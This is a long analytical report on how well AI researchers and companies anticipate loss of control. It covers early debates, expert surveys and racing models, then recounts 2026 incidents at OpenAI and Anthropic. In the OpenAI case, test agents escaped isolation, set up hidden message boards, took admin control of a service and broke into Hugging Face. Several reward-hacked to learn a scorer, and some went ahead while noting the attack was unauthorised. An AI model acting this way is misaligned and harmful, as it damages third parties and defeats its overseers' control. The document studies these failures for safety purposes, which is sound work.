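An accident also shows investigators which warnings to look for. Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew about the hazards behind disasters such as Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the loss of Challenger but did not act on them, and documents from each case support this. But suppose an industry's engineers write 1,000 urgent memos in ten years, and 990 concern faults that would never cause an accident. After a disaster, investigators will find the memo that predicted it and may overlook the other 999, whereas managers had to pick it out of all 1,000 beforehand.

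That is only a partial excuse. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer's memo described a mistake that operators had already made, and the remedy was cheap. Even without knowing which plant would fail, a manager could have seen that the memo deserved action. TEPCO's case is less clear, because its calculation used a disputed model and substantial flood protection would have been expensive. A fair test would give people a sample of old memos, including the false alarms, and ask which they would act on, without telling them which accidents happened.

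Choosing cases because they ended badly also makes it hard to measure the effect of confidence. If the whole American nuclear industry was convinced its plants were safe, then dozens of plants run with the same confidence had no similar accident in 1979. That conviction might have raised the danger at all of them, but it cannot explain why the core melted at Three Mile Island and not at another plant. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare more and less confident organisations running similar equipment, including those where nothing happened. Onagawa is a useful comparison with Fukushima Daiichi, but it is famous because the tsunami came. Plants built on high ground that never faced a large wave get less attention.

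The answer also depends on how success is measured. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats civilian nuclear power as largely well managed, despite its accidents. It puts the eventual deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster at about 4,000, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired electricity in 2010. Nuclear engineers could therefore have underestimated particular dangers while running an industry that killed fewer people than one of its main alternatives.

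The comparison should also include unfounded alarms. Before powerful particle accelerators began running on Long Island and near Geneva, some physicists suggested that their collisions might destroy the Earth. Experts assessed the risk, both machines ran, and no such disaster happened. Someone who studied only these cases might conclude that scientists worry too much.

The record of such extreme dangers also has a gap that better research cannot fill. If a community had overlooked a danger and destroyed humanity, nobody would be left to study its mistake. Humanity's survival is therefore weak evidence that the physicists and biologists judged these dangers well.

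## How seriously have AI researchers taken loss of control?

Some of the founders of computing asked whether intelligent machines might escape human control. In a BBC talk in May 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that a machine able to think might do so more intelligently than people. He imagined keeping such machines in their place, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In a lecture around the same time, he told his audience to expect the machines at some stage "to take control", but did not say how people might prevent it.

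In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined an ultraintelligent machine that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that he added a condition, that the machine must remain controllable. He found it curious that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction.

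I. J. Good's 1965 paper on ultraintelligent machines opened by claiming that human survival depended on building one early. In 1998 he wrote that he suspected the word "survival" should have been "extinction".

### Wiener and Samuel

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) started from a draughts program that Arthur Samuel of IBM had written to learn from experience. After 10 to 20 hours of play, the program could beat Samuel. Wiener argued that a machine that learns may develop strategies its programmers did not foresee, faster than they can follow.

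A machine that acts too fast for people to interrupt still pursues whatever purpose they have given it, which may differ from what they want. Wiener imagined a machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game leave out something the country cares about, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country. People might notice the mistake only after the machine had acted. He therefore thought that anyone who starts such a machine should be sure of its purpose first.

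Samuel published a refutation in *Science* four months later. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or are derived from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer has specified. Except in rare malfunctions, he held, a machine produces only what people have put into it. He thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think human will is an illusion.

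Samuel was right about where his program's behaviour came from, but the danger Wiener described doesn't require a machine to have a will. His war machine does exactly what its programmers told it to do. Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions even allow for this danger. Suppose someone tells a machine to cut a warehouse's electricity bill, and it switches off the freezers. Samuel could say that the programmer was at fault, and Wiener could agree, because he worried that the programmer would find out too late. They disagreed about whether programmers can work out the consequences of their instructions in time, and Samuel could not predict his own program's play well enough to beat it.

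Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he described the technology as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". About twenty years later, commenting on Wiener's work in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he still wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation". Samuel had read the warning and answered it with reasons, so he was not simply an enthusiast dismissing a danger. Wiener had also built automatic machinery himself, including a wartime device for predicting the paths of aircraft, so not all the doubters were outsiders.

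### What if we succeed?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argued that AI researchers had always aimed to match or surpass human intelligence but had given little or no thought to what would happen if they did. He compared them to people who send an out-of-office reply when a superior alien civilisation writes that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years.

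Russell blamed the field's idea of success. Researchers usually counted a machine as intelligent if its actions achieved its objectives. They earned credit for making machines better at reaching an objective, while choosing a safe objective was someone else's job. Because this focus on success was part of how the field defined its subject, it could affect even researchers with little enthusiasm for AI. Russell had raised the question himself in the first edition of his textbook, in 1995, which had a section called "What if we do succeed?", but the section reached no firm conclusion.

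In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. They were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, but they wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave. They also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

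The panel shows that at least some AI researchers had asked about loss of control. Its members' scepticism may have been reasonable given the evidence in 2009, when computers struggled to recognise everyday objects in photographs. But they published only a short summary of their conclusions, without an argument that critics could check step by step. By contrast, the physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere had written out their calculation and listed its weak points.

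Later sceptics gave more detailed replies. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a member of the panel, asked 193 AAAI fellows when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. He published the result under a headline claiming that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, so the 67.5% could include a fellow who expected it in 30 years and feared it.

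In 2019 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and a neuroscientist argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. They said people have that desire because they evolved, and nobody needs to build it into a machine. Russell answered that a machine told to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop anyone switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun thought nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine such an open-ended goal without safeguards. Samuel and Wiener had disagreed about much the same thing, but LeCun was predicting how the people who build AI would behave, and his critics can check that prediction against what those people do.

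### Asking thousands of researchers

These arguments involved a few well-known people. Surveys give a better idea of what the rest of the field thinks, though their results depend heavily on who replies. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) describe an early survey from 2012 and 2013, in which experts put the chance that very capable AI would turn out badly or extremely badly at about one in three. Many of the 170 respondents had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on human-level AI, so they were hardly typical of the field.

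AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has invited thousands of researchers who published at leading AI conferences to take its surveys. Katja Grace has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the organisation's *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part, about 15% of those contacted. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was higher because a minority gave very large figures.

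Other respondents, chosen at random, answered a version that attributed the same outcome to people's inability to control advanced AI systems. Their median was higher, at 10%. The two medians can't both be right, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction. The mention of control probably brought a particular danger to mind. The answers are better evidence that researchers take the danger seriously than of how likely it is.

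In January 2024, journalists reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of their power, so the headlines made the result sound more precise than it was.

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, or 10%, and analysed 1,580 after excluding people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment had doubled to 10%, while the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions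 of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. A quarter gave 1% or less, according to the quartiles in Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

The doubling of the median may exaggerate the change. People tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. The mean rose by just two percentage points.

Worried people may also have been more likely to reply. If researchers who gave at least 10% were twice as likely to respond as the others, they made up about 34% of those invited, compared with 51% of those who responded. That would still be a third of a large field. Self-selection can have much bigger effects when people know the topic in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard on AI and extinction gave a median answer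 of around 50% to a similar question before the event began.

More importantly for this report, the leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample, so the survey probably under-represents the researchers who build the most capable systems.

Extinction also isn't most researchers' main concern. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents in the fourth round thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. Researchers can give extinction a 10% chance and name something else first without contradicting themselves.

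### Why do researchers disagree?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 academics, industry professionals and AI safety researchers to find out why researchers' estimates differ so widely. The respondents, about 10% of the people he emailed, rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements.

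| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
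| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

(The first statement used the term AGI, which the survey defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.)

At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with the statements in both the second and last rows, that people overstate catastrophic risks and that researchers should be concerned about them. Respondents evidently didn't need to be very worried about these risks to agree that researchers should be concerned.

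Field found that people tended to see AI either as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and can be switched off by its users, or as an uncontrollable agent that will come to protect itself. Those who saw it as a tool tended to want human-level AI sooner and to know less about AI safety research.

Many respondents barely knew the ideas behind the worry. For instance, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the theory that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Russell's coffee example illustrates this theory. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods of supervising systems more capable than people), 15% believed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

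Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, the community's problem is ignorance rather than enthusiasm. But opinions could also affect familiarity, since worry could lead people to read about safety, while those who find the subject far-fetched have little reason to learn its vocabulary. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking people overstate the risks was only −0.23, so this knowledge accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Researchers can also see the danger without knowing the jargon, and about half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives.

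Each respondent also read one of four short passages, three of them warnings and the other a news article about preventing malicious use of AI. None of the passages changed opinions much, unlike the paragraph that changed students' ratings of nuclear power. People who know a technology well might be harder to sway, but this is weak evidence because only 87 people finished this part of the survey, or roughly 22 per passage. The whole sample included at most about 18 people from industry and ten safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

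### Hopeful and worried at once

Many researchers who expected AI to go well also saw danger in it, which suggests that they did not judge it from one overall feeling. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms people were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. About a third of all respondents therefore held both views.

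The affect heuristic describes a tendency rather than a rule, so this does not refute it. In Field's survey, people who wanted AI sooner did tend to worry less. They might have underrated the danger because they liked the technology, or wanted it soon because they had concluded, for other reasons, that people could control it.

AI experts are more hopeful about AI than the public is. In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts, whom it found through AI conferences, and 5,410 American adults, in a comparison published in 2025. Portfolio reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But Pew also found that more than half of each group worried that the government would regulate AI too loosely. The question about the next 20 years covered everything from medicine to jobs,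 so the gap does not show that the experts gave loss of control too little weight.

Comparisons on narrower questions don't show that experts consistently worry less than other people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events in other fields, gave 0.38%. But the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in mid-2026 the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. People can eventually check the answer to that question, though misuse could cause such an event as easily as loss of control.

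The public may now be more alarmed than either group. In a September 2026 Politico poll of 2,100 American adults, 63% saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. But respondents answered days after several AI researchers and executives had warned of that risk in the news.

### From one sentence to a call to slow down

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not mention loss of control, a probability or a remedy, so people could sign it whether they feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus or that AI would escape human control.

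Some company leaders have been more explicit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, giving a 10–25% chance that something would go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". It also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI calling superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

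By 2026 some AI researchers thought catastrophe could come within a decade. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on aligning language models, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

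Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, interviewed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The interviewers found people through their own contacts, and members of safety teams were over-represented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. People who use the term "criti-hype" have the same worry.

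In July 2026 staff of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", saying that AI systems across the industry were starting to help improve themselves. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Altman agreed that companies needed to slow down. Irving thought this did not go far enough. He told Reuters that the companies exaggerated how much their problem was one of coordination, and that any of them could stop on its own.

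Kommersant also reports that Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI models outside anyone's control might take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Unlike the 2023 statement, this scenario includes a mechanism and a timeframe, so people will be able to tell whether it happened.

LeCun remains the best-known dissenter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 0%, compared with about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he shared the Turing Award. In September 2026, according to the French magazine Alliancy, LeCun said that large language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Too much enthusiasm for these models can't explain his lack of concern, because he thinks less of them than most of his worried colleagues do.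 He does have a professional stake in the question, since he left Meta to found a company that takes a different approach to AI.

Even if LeCun is right about language models, less intelligent software can still get out of control. In 1988 a graduate student released a small program designed to spread across the early internet. It copied itself much faster than he had intended and clogged thousands of computers before he could do anything about it. Administrators eventually removed it, so the loss of control was temporary.

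The Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Someone who takes the danger seriously could still hold this view if they trusted each company to stop when it should. Researchers are also divided. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, 34% of respondents preferred faster progress over the next five years, 34% preferred slower progress and 29% preferred the current pace.

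### What an estimate leaves out

AI researchers have therefore commonly acknowledged the risk of losing control in general terms, more so than nuclear engineers did before Three Mile Island. Samuel, the AAAI panel and LeCun all considered loss of control but thought it unlikely. Russell's criticism applies best to the many researchers who were busy with other problems and, if Field's sample is representative, still know little about the arguments.

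None of this evidence shows how well AI researchers anticipate specific failures. An engineer who has found an unguarded route out of a test network could give the same 10% estimate in an AI Impacts survey as a colleague who has never looked for one. A third engineer who routinely closes every route she finds, but puts the chance at 0.1%, would look the most complacent of the three.

The surveys ask about future systems, often ones that can do every task better than people. Researchers could also test whether people anticipate specific ways of losing control. They could give the engineers in charge of an AI agent, and outsiders with the same documents, a day to list the ways the agent might get out of its test environment, then compare both lists with what it did. They would learn more if they also recorded which of the listed routes the engineers closed before the test began.

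Finding such faults also takes knowledge of both how current systems work and why a system might resist control, and people who have one don't always have the other. In Field's small sample, the safety researchers knew the most about why a machine might resist being switched off, but slightly less than the academics and industry professionals about ordinary machine learning. Many of those academics and professionals had never heard of the reasons a system might try to get around its controls.

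## What have AI companies done when warning signs appeared?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps.) Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since late May. OpenAI later published when staff saw these signs and what they decided, so the case is a better test than a survey of whether people anticipate specific problems. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and regained control within weeks, so this was not a full loss of control.

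### Eight weeks of signals

OpenAI intended most of its agents to work alone and many to have no internet access. During training in May, some agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that OpenAI had set up for another purpose, and some reached the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed both around 26 May. The report does not state whom the team told or what it did next.

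On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They also found that the agents were using the internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

The agents used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, cancelled the agents' access and rebuilt it with some of the flaws fixed. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered that the agents were communicating. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

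By the following day, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI's staff investigated again after another alert on 19 July, and on 20 July they realised that the attackers were probably their own agents. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

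### A limit that OpenAI had set in advance

The decision of 27 June looks poor even without hindsight, which makes all these signals look clearer than they were. OpenAI had already decided that the agents should be isolated, but when its responders found that they were not, the test continued. NASA made a similar choice when it kept flying the shuttle after O-ring damage had exceeded the calculated maximum.

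The responders had some excuse, because agents taking a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so most alerts about them may be harmless. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts its staff had investigated that summer and rightly dismissed. But these responders had more evidence than the alert alone, because they had investigated it and found the message board. Stopping the test would probably have cost little. If a pause cost $50,000 in delayed work and a break-in cost $50 million (both figures are invented), pausing would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in was above one in 1,000.

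On 5 July the staff took the problem much more seriously, but they treated it as a software fault. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it also first understood the attack on Hugging Face "primarily as a security issue". It concluded only later that the models had resorted to methods nobody intended because their tasks were hard. Lawrence Mulloy had reasoned in much the same way about the shuttle's burnt nozzle ring.

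OpenAI published two accounts of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a summary for a wider audience, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have". Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

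### What outsiders could check

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, spent six days at OpenAI examining the attack. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

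They also found that activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, though they did not know why. Nobody at OpenAI had noticed the attack yet. It seems to have wound down largely on its own, so longer runs might have done more damage.

The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators acknowledged that, while negotiating the text, they considered whether a bad experience would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stood by their conclusions.

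Almost all the records the reviewers examined dated from 7 July or later, and their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training. The public account of who knew what in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI, which had hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. Within days of the first disclosure, executives elsewhere in the industry had pressed for more detail, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). When the full report came out a month later, the headline of Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) still advertised a list of what OpenAI had not disclosed.

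### Rewarding the right answer

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When agents could not find an answer honestly, they looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

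AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI had studied it for about ten years. In a well-known early example, a program playing a boat-racing game circled repeatedly, collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. So OpenAI knew the general danger well, but it did not anticipate that agents stuck on a hacking test might hack another company.

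OpenAI's training may have encouraged its agents to break rules. Some agents received a reward for reaching the right result by forbidden means, which made similar behaviour more likely. When OpenAI's researchers reviewed the records after the attack on Hugging Face, they found that agents had probed outside their permitted bounds more and more often during one training run. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune, explains that developers can watch scores rise without seeing the bad habits a model is picking up.

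It also describes an analysis of the July test by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. An agent that could not solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or the scorer caught it cheating. Suppose a pass is worth 1, a fail is worth 0, and a cheat gets away with it with probability *q*. An agent that admits defeat gets 0, while one that cheats gets *q* on average, so cheating pays however small *q* is. If the scorer instead deducted *k* points for cheating, it would pay only when

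*q* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

An agent would need a better than even chance of getting away with it if the penalty were 1 point, and a chance above 90% if the penalty were 9 points.

These graders rewarded success in a very literal sense, because they gave more weight to whether an agent had the answer than to how it got it. This focus on success doesn't depend on enthusiasm, since a pessimistic engineer using the same graders would have trained the same behaviour. OpenAI now makes more use of graders that check an agent's methods and reward it for stopping when a task is impossible.

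### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic has a reputation for caution, but on 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had configured wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency. The incidents dated back to April. In September Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

Anthropic at first regarded these warning signs as operational failures. It later changed its view and admitted that its pre-release tests had not anticipated them. So both companies started by looking for a mistake in the set-up and found one.

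The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes opportunity and propensity among its three conditions. A badly configured test explains a model's opportunity to reach a real organisation, but not its propensity to break in. OpenAI's repairs on 5 and 6 July removed one opportunity without changing the agents' propensity, and the agents soon found another way out. Both companies had written about models that might evade control, but their first instinct was still to ask which setting was wrong.

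### Is this the normalization of deviance?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies show signs of the normalization of deviance, the process by which NASA came to accept burnt O-rings. They identify four causes from the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Pressure to deliver makes safety work look like an obstacle, until people who want to wait have to prove that going ahead is dangerous. Past success gives false assurance. Information about risk fails to reach the people who could act on it, and outside oversight weakens.

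Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator. According to Barkett and colleagues, AI companies have even more freedom because they write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide what to do about the results.

They cite the Hugging Face incident as evidence. Information certainly failed to reach the right people, since on-call staff found a message board on 27 June that the leaders handling the July response did not know about. But if deviance had become normal over those weeks, OpenAI's staff should have grown more relaxed each time nothing terrible followed. Instead, their known reactions grew firmer. They let a test continue in June but shut down a service in July. The leaders also could not have got used to a message board they had never heard of.

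The argument works better for reward hacking. According to OpenAI's technical report, reward hacking is a common problem that occurs in all of today's most advanced language models. Developers had seen models cheat for years, usually by looking up an answer, and had patched most of the tricks they found. Developers who regard cheating as a routine nuisance may be slow to notice when it escalates to breaking into computer systems. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, but nobody has published the internal discussions that would show it.

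Barkett and colleagues write that "consistency is not proof", because resignations and rewritten safety policies could also come from companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases cannot show how often such drift ends in disaster. They also accept that people in AI are much more aware of the risks than people at NASA or Boeing were, though they doubt that awareness is enough.

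One proposed way to tell drift from learning is to check whether companies loosen their safety policies in response to competition, which would suggest drift, or change them when new evidence about safety arrives, which would suggest learning. Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's rules since July are an example of learning. Responders to the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas in June the test continued by default. Two examples are far too few to establish whether companies are drifting or learning, but the companies publish successive versions of their policies, so researchers could check dozens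 of changes.

### The company or the model?

Kroll and colleagues also see the preconditions of disaster in technology companies, including permanent rush and a culture of "no bad news". They give the example of Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk staff found in a stress test that its bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. It collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen.

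Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone buried bad news in this way. Another of their lessons, that a system made of safe components can still be unsafe, fits the incident better. OpenAI had tested the environment that was supposed to contain the agents, but the agents got out through a supporting service connected to it.

Kroll and colleagues reject questions that treat risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, especially when those questions draw attention away from the people, incentives and equipment around real systems. OpenAI's later experiments partly support them, because the same model was far more dangerous in one setting than in another. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get.

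The model's behaviour also mattered. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but went ahead anyway, while others called it unethical and took no part. Studying only OpenAI's management could not explain why agents in the same test acted differently. It would also miss the role of training, because a company with perfect internal communication could still reward a model for cheating.

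### Racing

Fear of losing to a rival may also lead a company to take risks that it understands. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), where several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus care wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of care. If the AI is not safe, it causes a disaster.

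A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* measures how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes care *s*, the other team can let it win and expect (1 − *e*)*s*. To overtake, it would have to reduce its own care to just below *s* − Δ, which would then be its chance of building a safe AI. Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, or in other words if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. So the most care that the leader can take without being overtaken is

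*s* = Δ/*e*

or full care, if Δ/*e* is more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Disaster if losing is worthless (*e* = 1) | Disaster if losing is half as good as winning (*e* = 0.5) | Disaster if losing is nearly as good (*e* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

In this model, both teams know the exact chance of disaster and neither is swayed by enthusiasm. The leader accepts the risk because taking more care would let its rival win. Anthropic's policy change in February follows similar logic, since the company tied its willingness to pause to the size of its lead. The change is therefore good evidence of competitive pressure, but it does little to show that Anthropic had misjudged the danger.

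The model is much simpler than the industry, which has no single finishing line and where nobody knows the chance of disaster. It also explains OpenAI's general priorities better than its decisions that summer. Letting one test continue after 27 June can't have given the company much advantage over its rivals. But OpenAI had not extended its best monitoring to these tests, and it says the security work it did afterwards came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". A company in a close race has a reason to put off that kind of work. Jacob Coxon also warned about this kind of pressure when he left Anthropic.

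### New behaviour and ordinary mistakes

OpenAI called the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "an absolutely wild incident" and described what had surprised them. If people who study AI risk for a living were surprised, it is harder to blame OpenAI's failure to foresee the attack on enthusiasm for its own models. Surprise became a weaker excuse over time, though. Agents that messaged each other and reached the internet were new in May, but by 5 July two groups of OpenAI staff had seen at least part of this behaviour.

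Ordinary mistakes also played a large part. OpenAI ran these tests with reduced safeguards to measure everything the models could do. It already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded attack with its new monitoring in place. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was an easy test because OpenAI had already studied the attack and knew what to look for.

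Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect tighter controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Still, the company where the July attack happened had a suitable monitor and had not switched it on where it was most needed.

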